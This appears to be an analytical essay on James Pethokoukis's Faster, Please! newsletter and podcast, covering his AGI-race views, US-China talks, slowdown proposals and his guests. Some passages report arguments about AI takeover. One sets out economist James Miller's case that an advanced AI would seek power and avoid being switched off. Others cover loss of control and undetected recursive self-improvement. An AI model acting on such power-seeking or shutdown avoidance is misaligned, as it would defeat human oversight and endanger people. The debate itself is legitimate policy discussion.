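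The essay uses the Cold War to explain why he wanted talks with China anyway. Nikita Khrushchev could not sleep for days after his first full briefing on nuclear weapons. Eisenhower and Truman were frightened too, yet the two sides still misread each other. Pethokoukis drew on the strategist James Schlesinger, who thought that American planners, influenced by the memory of Pearl Harbor, had rushed to close bomber and missile gaps that turned out not to exist. The Soviets, remembering the German invasion of 1941, had put more into shorter-range forces for a war in Europe. Pethokoukis concluded that AI powers should find out as soon as possible what their rivals believe about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human mental work, and how they would act if it arrived.

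Such talks don't require either side to slow down, so they are compatible with racing. But the history also weakens the case for the race. If American planners once armed against an imaginary lead, they could do so again. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, discusses the common argument that America can't slow down because China won't. He found that people in the AI industry often used it to defend American strategy just after saying they were not China experts. He also notes that several AI experts had long insisted that China was not "AGI-pilled". American progress may itself have changed Chinese views, since Fedasiuk told Pethokoukis that Mythos had sent "a real tremor" through China's national security apparatus.

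Two months after the Cold War essay, the White House published its AI Action Plan. In *Trump's New AI Plan Is Necessary but Insufficient*, Pethokoukis (2025) welcomed the plan's support for research, faster permits, a stronger power grid and exports of American AI to allies. He preferred to deal with harms as they appeared, an approach he called "proactionary rather than precautionary." But he complained that the 28-page plan had almost nothing on AGI or superintelligence. He put the chance of machines outthinking their creators and acting against their wishes at "likely not zero", and pointed to other people's proposals for deterrence, controls on computing power and monitoring of frontier models. He asked what a Trump version of such plans would look like but did not offer one.

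The argument for racing also depends on what would happen if China won. In July 2025, according to the catalogue, Pethokoukis wrote that a world with Chinese-developed AGI would be "far worse and possibly irreparable" for human freedom. In *Yes, deep concern about China should influence AI policy in Washington*, Pethokoukis (2026) asked readers to imagine that a Chinese company had unveiled the first powerful large language model in late 2022, with American efforts a year or two behind. He returned to the subject on 15 September 2026 in "Losing the AGI Race to China Would Be Bad".

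This claim is easiest to accept if the winner can control what it builds, and Pethokoukis says nobody has shown how to do that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States has an 80% chance of reaching AGI first if it races and a 60% chance if it slows down. Suppose also that the winner, whichever country it is, loses control 10% of the time in a race and 5% of the time if America slows. Racing then cuts the chance of AGI under Chinese control from 38% to 18%, but raises the chance of uncontrolled AGI from 5% to 10%. If both outcomes are compared with AGI under American control, racing is the better choice only if uncontrolled AGI is less than four times as bad as Chinese control. Someone who expects loss of control to mean extinction may well think it is more than four times as bad.

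In May 2026, the US and China moved toward the talks Pethokoukis had asked for. After a summit in Beijing, President Trump said he and President Xi had discussed working together on "guardrails", and China's foreign ministry announced a dialogue, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #73*. US officials said talks were possible because America was ahead, which supports Pethokoukis's case for both racing China and talking to it. But the planned agenda was narrower than his. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of keeping the most powerful models away from non-state actors.

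A supporter of regulation told Fortune (2026) that the "China card" had lost its force as an argument against domestic rules. Pethokoukis's May essay appeared the next day, with a subtitle insisting that the argument must still be made. AEI published more than one view. The summary of its *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), from the same week as his September article, advises a government considering pacing to get serious about "reciprocal Chinese restraint."

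### Will anyone slow AI down?

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, which means limiting its speed without necessarily stopping it. The next day, Pethokoukis restated his support for continued progress and explained why he had doubted that government would do much to delay it. He cited his experience following social media regulation, AI's potential benefits, political polarisation, the Trump administration's inability to carry out a major governance effort, and competition with China.

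These reasons cast more doubt on a slowdown than on regulation. Illinois passed its audit law with bipartisan support, so polarisation did not stop legislators there. But neither audits nor published frameworks limit how fast a company develops AI. The reason about the Trump administration will also stop applying when that administration leaves office.

Pethokoukis did not expect profit-seeking companies to slow down on their own either, and he read the letter as a sign that they recognised a collective action problem. Each might accept a limit that also bound its rivals, but could lose customers if it slowed alone. Amodei's November commitments are a small test of this prediction. Anthropic would try waiting 14 days before using a new model for AI research. Lifland estimated that keeping up such a wait throughout a period of very rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research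 by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would delay them by about two months and 3.5 to 5 months respectively. Anthropic's voluntary step counts against Pethokoukis's prediction, but it is small enough that the prediction has held up fairly well.

In the same July post, he acknowledged that warnings from chief executives, local opposition to data centres, the OpenAI hack and further letters might produce an intentional slowdown after all. He suggested that paced development might have been "in the price all along", which could explain why forecasts of AGI's arrival had been moving later on Metaculus, a forecasting site, and Kalshi, a prediction market, despite a lot of news about rapid progress.

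That is possible, but only if forecasters thought there was a substantial chance of a slowdown. Suppose they give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by a certain date, and good news would raise this to 60% without a slowdown, while a serious slowdown would lower it to 20%. For the overall forecast to fall to 45% despite the news, they would have to put the chance of a slowdown at 37.5% (0.625 × 60% + 0.375 × 20% = 45%). Pethokoukis says he was deeply skeptical over the same period.

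There are simpler explanations. A forecast date can move later just because time passes. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, the date by which it has a 50% chance of having arrived is always about six and a half years away, so each year without AGI makes that date a year later. The wording of the question also matters, because progress in coding or mathematics may barely affect the forecast if AGI must also perform physical tasks to count. Forecasters may also have expected even faster progress than they saw, or they may share Pethokoukis's view that real-world bottlenecks will slow AI's effects.

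By November some prominent forecasts had moved the other way. The AI Futures Project, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. This forecast is compatible with Pethokoukis's theory because it sets aside the possibility of a slowdown, which he thought the markets had included. A revision by the forecasting group Sentinel is harder to reconcile with his theory. Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Nextgov/FCW reported in *"I was seriously wrong"* (November 2026), after two months in which calls for a slowdown had become much louder. Neither forecast settles whether he is right, because these forecasters are different from those on Metaculus and Kalshi. A proper test would be to ask the same people for two dates, one assuming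 a slowdown and one assuming none.

### The September argument

The calls grew louder after Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 9 September, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown, and the heads of several rival companies agreed. Senator Bernie Sanders was drafting a bill to ban superintelligence, with 20-year prison sentences for violators. Smith (2026) recounted these events in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* and pointed out that the underlying fear was old. In a 2024 survey of thousands of AI researchers, the median respondent gave human extinction or a similar disaster a probability of 5–10%.

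In his "techno-panic" article of 21 September, Pethokoukis called demands for a permanent ban "inevitable" because he saw the aversion to technology behind them across the political spectrum. A permanent ban is much easier to argue against than a slowdown, and Amodei also rejects stopping development. Explaining why people want a ban doesn't show whether they are right, and aversion to technology is an especially poor explanation for warnings from people who build AI.

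Noah Smith is an economics writer who, like Pethokoukis, generally favours technological progress. In his subtitle, he recommends making both skeptics and China "properly scared". This assumes fear could change Chinese policy, whereas Pethokoukis had listed competition with China among the reasons to expect no slowdown. The two also disagree about warnings, which Pethokoukis had argued in 2025 could make people fatalistic. Pethokoukis's own account of the Cold War gives Smith some support, because in it Khrushchev lost sleep over nuclear weapons until he convinced himself that nobody could ever use them, but the arms race continued.

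The writer Venkatesh Rao argues in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026) that pacing would make AI progress faster overall, which he sums up as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". A slower pace could do this, for example, by preventing an accident that would set the whole industry back. If pacing delayed AI by one year, it would still save time on average if it cut the chance of a twenty-year halt by more than five percentage points.

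Pethokoukis had discussed a similar danger in an August issue of Faster, Please! about public hostility to data centres. He described how nuclear power lost public trust over decades, ending with the accident at Three Mile Island. But he thought economics had hurt nuclear power as much as public opinion had, and that investors would keep building data centres as long as they expected a return. He advised the industry to offer a less frightening vision of the future, which might calm voters but would not prevent an accident.

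Lifland goes furthest: he would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that America is serious, and then negotiate a deal. He thinks a deal is probably necessary because making the risks of superintelligence very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have America resume as slowly as it could without losing.

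Lifland and Pethokoukis both want talks with China, and both say that nobody yet knows how to align an AI smarter than people. They disagree about what should come first. If Bessent is right that China is talking because America is ahead, a pause would give up some of the lead that brought China to the talks. But talks are pointless while America keeps racing if China sees the racing as proof that no deal would hold. Vance faced the same difficulty in an interview that Pethokoukis quoted in 2025, saying he did not know whether the government could pause AI, because China might carry on.

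### What has changed since 2025

Pethokoukis now accepts rules for AI developers themselves. In May 2025 he wanted regulation to focus on particular applications. A year later, he wanted developers to disclose their safety practices and submit to outside checks, whatever their models were used for. He would still let companies train and release what they like, and he still opposes pauses and approval before release. He supports racing China as strongly as before.

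His predictions about what governments will do have changed more. In 2025 he thought an AI slowdown would be hard to achieve because there were economic and security reasons to keep racing, but by July 2026 he considered one possible. In August he asked Fedasiuk on the Faster, Please! podcast whether security fears might lead the government to lock down AI models so that people couldn't use them. He added that he might not have asked that four months earlier.

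## Who appears in the newsletter, and whom does it reach?

Pethokoukis interviews a wider range of people about AI than his own opinions would suggest, including some who expect it to end in disaster. His audience is harder to describe. There are chart positions, endorsements and reposts by his guests' employers, but none of these shows that the newsletter has changed a government decision.

### Who talks about AI on the podcast

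Pethokoukis released 50 episodes of the Faster, Please! podcast between 19 April 2024 and 28 April 2026, and three more by 21 July. Sixteen of the 53 titles mention AI, AGI or superintelligence. The interview with Toby Ord brings the number of AI episodes to seventeen, since more than a third of it was about AI. Seven episodes were about space and three about nuclear power.

The table sorts the seventeen guests by the main subject of their interviews, based on each interview's title and list of topics. Some placements are debatable. Miles Brundage discussed benefits as well as risks, and Sebastian Mallaby spent part of his interview on regulation.

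| Main subject | Guests | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers and how to contain them | Toby Ord, Dan Hendrycks, Miles Brundage, James Miller | 4 |
| Work, productivity and research | Guy Ben-Ishai, Robin Hanson, Michael Chui, Daniel Rock, Erik Brynjolfsson | 5 |
| Law and government policy | Adam Thierer, Séb Krier, Neil Chilson, Dean Ball | 4 |
| Where advanced AI could lead | Nick Bostrom, Jamie Metzl, Tom Davidson, Sebastian Mallaby | 4 |

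All four guests in the first row appeared between January and October 2025. Pethokoukis had been more dismissive of their concerns in 2024. That May, he introduced Thierer on Faster, Please! by contrasting the real threat of losing America's competitive edge with AI's "supposed 'existential risk'". In November, he told Chilson he worried that Elon Musk might bring fears of extinction back into White House discussions. But in October 2025, he told listeners that the interview with Miller was for readers who thought he spent too little time on AI's downsides.

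### The guests who stress danger

Ord, an Oxford researcher, was a returning guest. Pethokoukis had interviewed him on Political Economy about *The Precipice*, Ord's 2020 book on existential risk. In January 2025, Pethokoukis told Faster, Please! listeners that he loved the book and often mentioned it in his writing, and he asked Ord how each of the main threats had changed since 2020.

Ord had become less worried about climate change. The world was clearly not on the worst path for emissions and probably not on the second worst. Scientists had also narrowed their estimate of how much doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet, from 1.5–4.5 degrees Celsius to 2.5–4. Ord is a useful guest for an audience of optimists because he lowers his estimates of risk when the evidence improves, which makes him hard to dismiss as a habitual pessimist.

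Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. He came on in May 2025 to discuss *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper he wrote with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. The paper describes "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a form of deterrence in which any country that tries to dominate through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project first, through cyberattacks or, at the extreme, strikes on its data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors also want countries to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and to compete by strengthening their economies and armed forces.

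Pethokoukis asked Hendrycks whether his security concerns came from AI as it was then or from what he expected in five years. Hendrycks said he was mostly concerned about the trajectory. He said AI could already help with some virology but still couldn't do "very interesting cyber offense". Less than a year later, Mythos had alarmed the White House with its ability in cyber offense, so Hendrycks was right to look ahead.

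Unlike a nuclear power, which can wait for an attack and then retaliate, a country relying on his form of deterrence has to notice its rival's project and sabotage it before it succeeds. Large data centres are easy to see, but an interview later that year suggested that the decisive progress might be harder to spot.

In November 2025 Davidson, the researcher at Forethought, explained to Pethokoukis how AI could improve very quickly without any new chips or factories, so that a rival watching construction sites would see nothing unusual. He cited an estimate by the research group Epoch that running an AI system of a given ability becomes 10 to 1,000 times cheaper each year. Once AI can do everything human AI researchers do, a tenfold saving lets the same chips run ten times as many automated researchers, which then look for further savings.

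Whether this loop speeds up or gradually stops depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Chui, who studies AI at the consultancy McKinsey, told Faster, Please! in July that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research had halved every nine years for decades. If AI research follows the same pattern, ten times as many researchers may produce far less than ten times the progress.

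Pethokoukis raised a different objection with Davidson, his usual one about the gap between AI's test results and its productive use. Davidson agreed that the gap matters in most industries. A car manufacturer, for example, depends on a long supply chain and on knowledge that workers have never written down. But AI researchers work entirely on computers, and much of their work is coding, where a test can often show immediately whether the code works. So the bottlenecks that Pethokoukis expects to slow AI's economic effects might barely slow AI research.

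In September 2025, Pethokoukis raised the same disagreement between economists and technologists with Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. He described an event where he had asked an economist and the head of an AI company how AI might change people's lives. The economist imagined better notes from doctor's appointments, while the executive thought death could be optional within a decade. Brundage said on Faster, Please! that the two views weren't necessarily incompatible. He thought AI researchers sometimes underestimate how hard it is to put the technology to use, and economists sometimes underestimate how fast it is improving.

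Pethokoukis suggested that many people now thought superintelligence was further away than they had believed. Brundage answered that expert opinion had converged. A few years earlier, the usual view was that AGI was decades away. By 2025 the argument was mostly over whether it would arrive within a few years or in about ten, and even well-known skeptics such as Gary Marcus had moved closer.

### A free-market doomer

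Miller, an economist at Smith College, shares Pethokoukis's faith in markets but disagrees with him most sharply. He told Pethokoukis that becoming an "AI doomer" had been like losing his religion, because he now thinks markets are pushing humanity towards a technology that will destroy it.

He first argued that AI will surpass people. He said it would be an odd coincidence if machines could get no better than humans, and that chess programs are already so good that a human partner adds nothing. He also pointed to the stock market, where investors have bet trillions of dollars on AI.

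The second part of his case is instrumental convergence. Nobody knows what an advanced AI's ultimate goal will be, but almost any goal is easier to reach with more power, more computing resources and no risk of being switched off. An AI that is merely indifferent to people might fill the world with data centres and poison the atmosphere in the process. Miller guessed that superintelligence would arrive within three years and that people would then lose control. The instrumental convergence argument depends on the AI pursuing its goal almost without limit, because an AI that stops once it has done enough would have much less reason to take over.

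Pethokoukis's best reply was a question about the bond market. If investors expected AI to cause a burst of growth, he said, demand for capital should be pushing up interest rates, and he didn't see much sign of that. Miller admitted that he hadn't been watching bonds for that signal and that Pethokoukis might be right.

Growiec and Prettner's work on impatience implies that a risk of extinction also discourages saving, so the objection goes further than Pethokoukis took it. In a common textbook formula, the interest rate after inflation equals people's impatience, plus the yearly risk of extinction, plus the growth rate multiplied by risk aversion. With impatience of 1%, growth of 2%, risk aversion of 1 and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. Expected growth of 20% would raise it to 21%, while an expected 10% yearly risk of extinction, with growth still at 2%, would raise it to 13%.

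Miller's evidence from the stock market has a similar problem, because investors who pay many times a company's yearly profit for its shares don't expect the world to end in three years. Their purchases support his view that AI will become very capable but count against his view of what happens next. The investors could be wrong, since buying shares in a chipmaker doesn't require an opinion about extinction.

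### Economists and analysts in 2026

In 2026 Pethokoukis returned to guests who mainly discuss how quickly businesses and governments will adapt. In March he and Ball discussed public pessimism, audits, self-improving AI and the risk of the government nationalising AI companies, according to *The Age of AI, an update* in Faster, Please!. Ball had recently advised on AI in the White House science office. He had opposed California's 2024 AI safety bill but supported its successor, SB 53, after seeing what newer models could do.

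Rock, an economist at the Wharton School, was a guest in April. Faster, Please!'s *The future of work in an age of AI* covers the difference between jobs that are "exposed" to AI, which can help with some of their tasks, and jobs that AI could take over completely. It also covers the "productivity J-curve". When a firm adopts a major new technology, it has to redesign its work and retrain its staff. If it takes five of its hundred workers off their usual jobs to do this, measured output falls by about 5% for the same hours of work, even though the firm is building something valuable. Productivity rises only later, when the new methods start to produce results.

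Brynjolfsson used the same idea in June in Faster, Please!'s *AI, jobs, and productivity*, where he called AI's returns so far "somewhat disappointing" but natural, since steam and electricity took decades to produce returns. Both economists support Pethokoukis's case for patience, but their views are not independent evidence, because they developed the J-curve together.

Brynjolfsson was less reassuring about the long run. He expects people and machines to work together for several decades, and thinks most of his friends in Silicon Valley are far too early in predicting that human work will become unnecessary. But if AI eventually does almost everything, he worries less about poverty than about people losing their freedom and their say in decisions. He told Faster, Please! that society should not go "infinitely fast", and recommended spending much more on economic statistics so that governments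 can see what is happening.

Mallaby, who appeared in July, had become more pessimistic while writing a book about the Google DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis. Hassabis agreed to sell his company to Google on condition that a board would oversee safety and ethics, then spent three years in a secret legal fight to get Google to honour the agreement. By the end of the story, he was competing with several other labs, and stopping his own work would hardly have slowed the race. Mallaby told Pethokoukis that he would probably prefer AI that can build its own successor to arrive in ten years rather than three or four.

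Pethokoukis found it remarkable that Hassabis had once expected a single careful lab to develop AI for everyone, given how much money was at stake. Mallaby agreed that this expectation looked "crazy" in retrospect, but said that in 2010 so few people believed in powerful AI that they could all fit into one conference. He was more hopeful about regulation because, he said, governments know where the data centres are and companies can't hide them.

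Pethokoukis tends to be gentler with guests than with documents. In *FP! Week In Review #41*, which included Mallaby's transcript, he dismissed "AI 2040", a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence. He found its economics absurd, especially growth averaging 100% a year through 2037 while employment falls to 12%, and suggested that one absurd premise might discredit the whole scenario. That doesn't follow, because a forecast can be wrong about growth and still right about the dangers, and Pethokoukis himself thinks superintelligence could arrive soon.

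### Is the newsletter simply pro-AI?

Pethokoukis can fairly be called pro-AI, since he wants companies to develop the technology quickly, but the label doesn't fit his guests well. He has given a full episode to someone who expects AI to kill everyone, and another to Hanson, a former AI researcher who thinks people have wrongly predicted the end of work about every thirty years since the 1930s.

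The mix still leans towards people who work with the industry. Krier and Ben-Ishai worked for Google when they appeared. Chui worked for McKinsey's AI unit, Brynjolfsson co-founded a company that helps firms profit from AI, and Hendrycks advised Musk's company xAI. None of the seventeen interviews was mainly about harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance or the use of artists' work without permission. A listener would hear a good debate about whether AI will transform the world, but much less about people who object to how companies use it now.

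An earlier guest, the economist Simon Johnson, who co-wrote *Power and Progress*, came closer to that criticism. He discussed misconceptions held by techno-optimists, according to a notice from his research centre at MIT.

### How large is the audience?

Based on the available figures, the podcast's audience seems modest, but the size of the newsletter's is largely unclear. Reletter, a newsletter directory, lists Faster, Please! at numbers 132 and 42 in Substack's charts, without naming the categories or dates. Number 42 in a small category could mean fewer readers than number 132 in a large one. Reletter shows its subscriber figure only to paying customers.

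Pethokoukis's podcast reached number 84 among technology podcasts on Apple in Britain on 1 October 2024, five days after he released an interview with Noah Smith. Smith has a popular newsletter, and some of his readers may have briefly raised the podcast's ranking. In early 2026, the podcast had a perfect score on Apple's American site, but from only ten ratings.

Smith also recommends the newsletter, and Pethokoukis quotes him on its front page along with two other writers, Anton Howes and David H Dennis. Howes values it for "a much-needed hit of techno-optimism", and Dennis likes it for similar reasons. These endorsements probably attract mostly readers who already like this kind of writing. Pethokoukis seems to expect such readers, since he opens his episode notes by greeting "my fellow pro-growth/progress/abundance Up Wingers". But the complaints about his coverage of AI's dangers show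 that not all his readers agree with him.

AEI and CNBC give him access to people who would never subscribe to a newsletter about progress. His post at a Washington think tank may also help him attract guests. In July 2024, Faster, Please! ran his interview with Mike Goff, then the acting head of the Energy Department's nuclear office. But AEI's politics may put off some of the people he would need to persuade. At least nine of the 53 guests worked for free-market or conservative think tanks: two each at AEI and the Abundance Institute, and one each at Cato, the Manhattan Institute, R Street, the Foundation for American Innovation and the American Action Forum.

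### Who passes it on?

Guests' employers republish some of the material. R Street Institute's *My chat with tech policy analyst Adam Thierer on regulating AI* reproduces Pethokoukis's introduction, including his line about "AI doomers", and links to the transcript. This brings the interview to people who follow technology policy, although they were probably reading Thierer already. MIT's notice about Johnson credits AEI's Political Economy podcast, even though the interview was episode 28 of the newsletter's own show, so a count of mentions of Faster, Please! would miss it.

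*The Conservative Futurist* brought Pethokoukis invitations from podcasts besides those of ITIF and CEI. In October 2023 he discussed AI as a general-purpose technology, and the risk of companies capturing their regulators, on Infinite Loops (2023). He returned to both themes in his 2026 essay against official approval of AI models. He also discussed the book on *Conservative Futurism*, an episode of Tech Policy Podcast from the think tank TechFreedom. These appearances show that other hosts found his ideas interesting, but not necessarily that they judged the book favourably.

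### Does it change policy?

The evidence that the newsletter influenced legislation is weak even in Illinois, where the governor signed the audit law about two months after Pethokoukis proposed his report card. The ideas are similar and the dates are close, but establishing influence would take a statement from a lawmaker or official that they had drawn on the newsletter, or proof in a bill's drafting history. Pethokoukis also wasn't the first to suggest audits. He had discussed them with Ball in March, more than six weeks before his own essay.

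That interview points to influence in the other direction, from the guests to Pethokoukis. He had also interviewed Hendrycks about deterrence two months before he mentioned it as an option in his essay on the White House's AI plan. He may have reached both positions on his own, but he had heard the arguments from his guests first.
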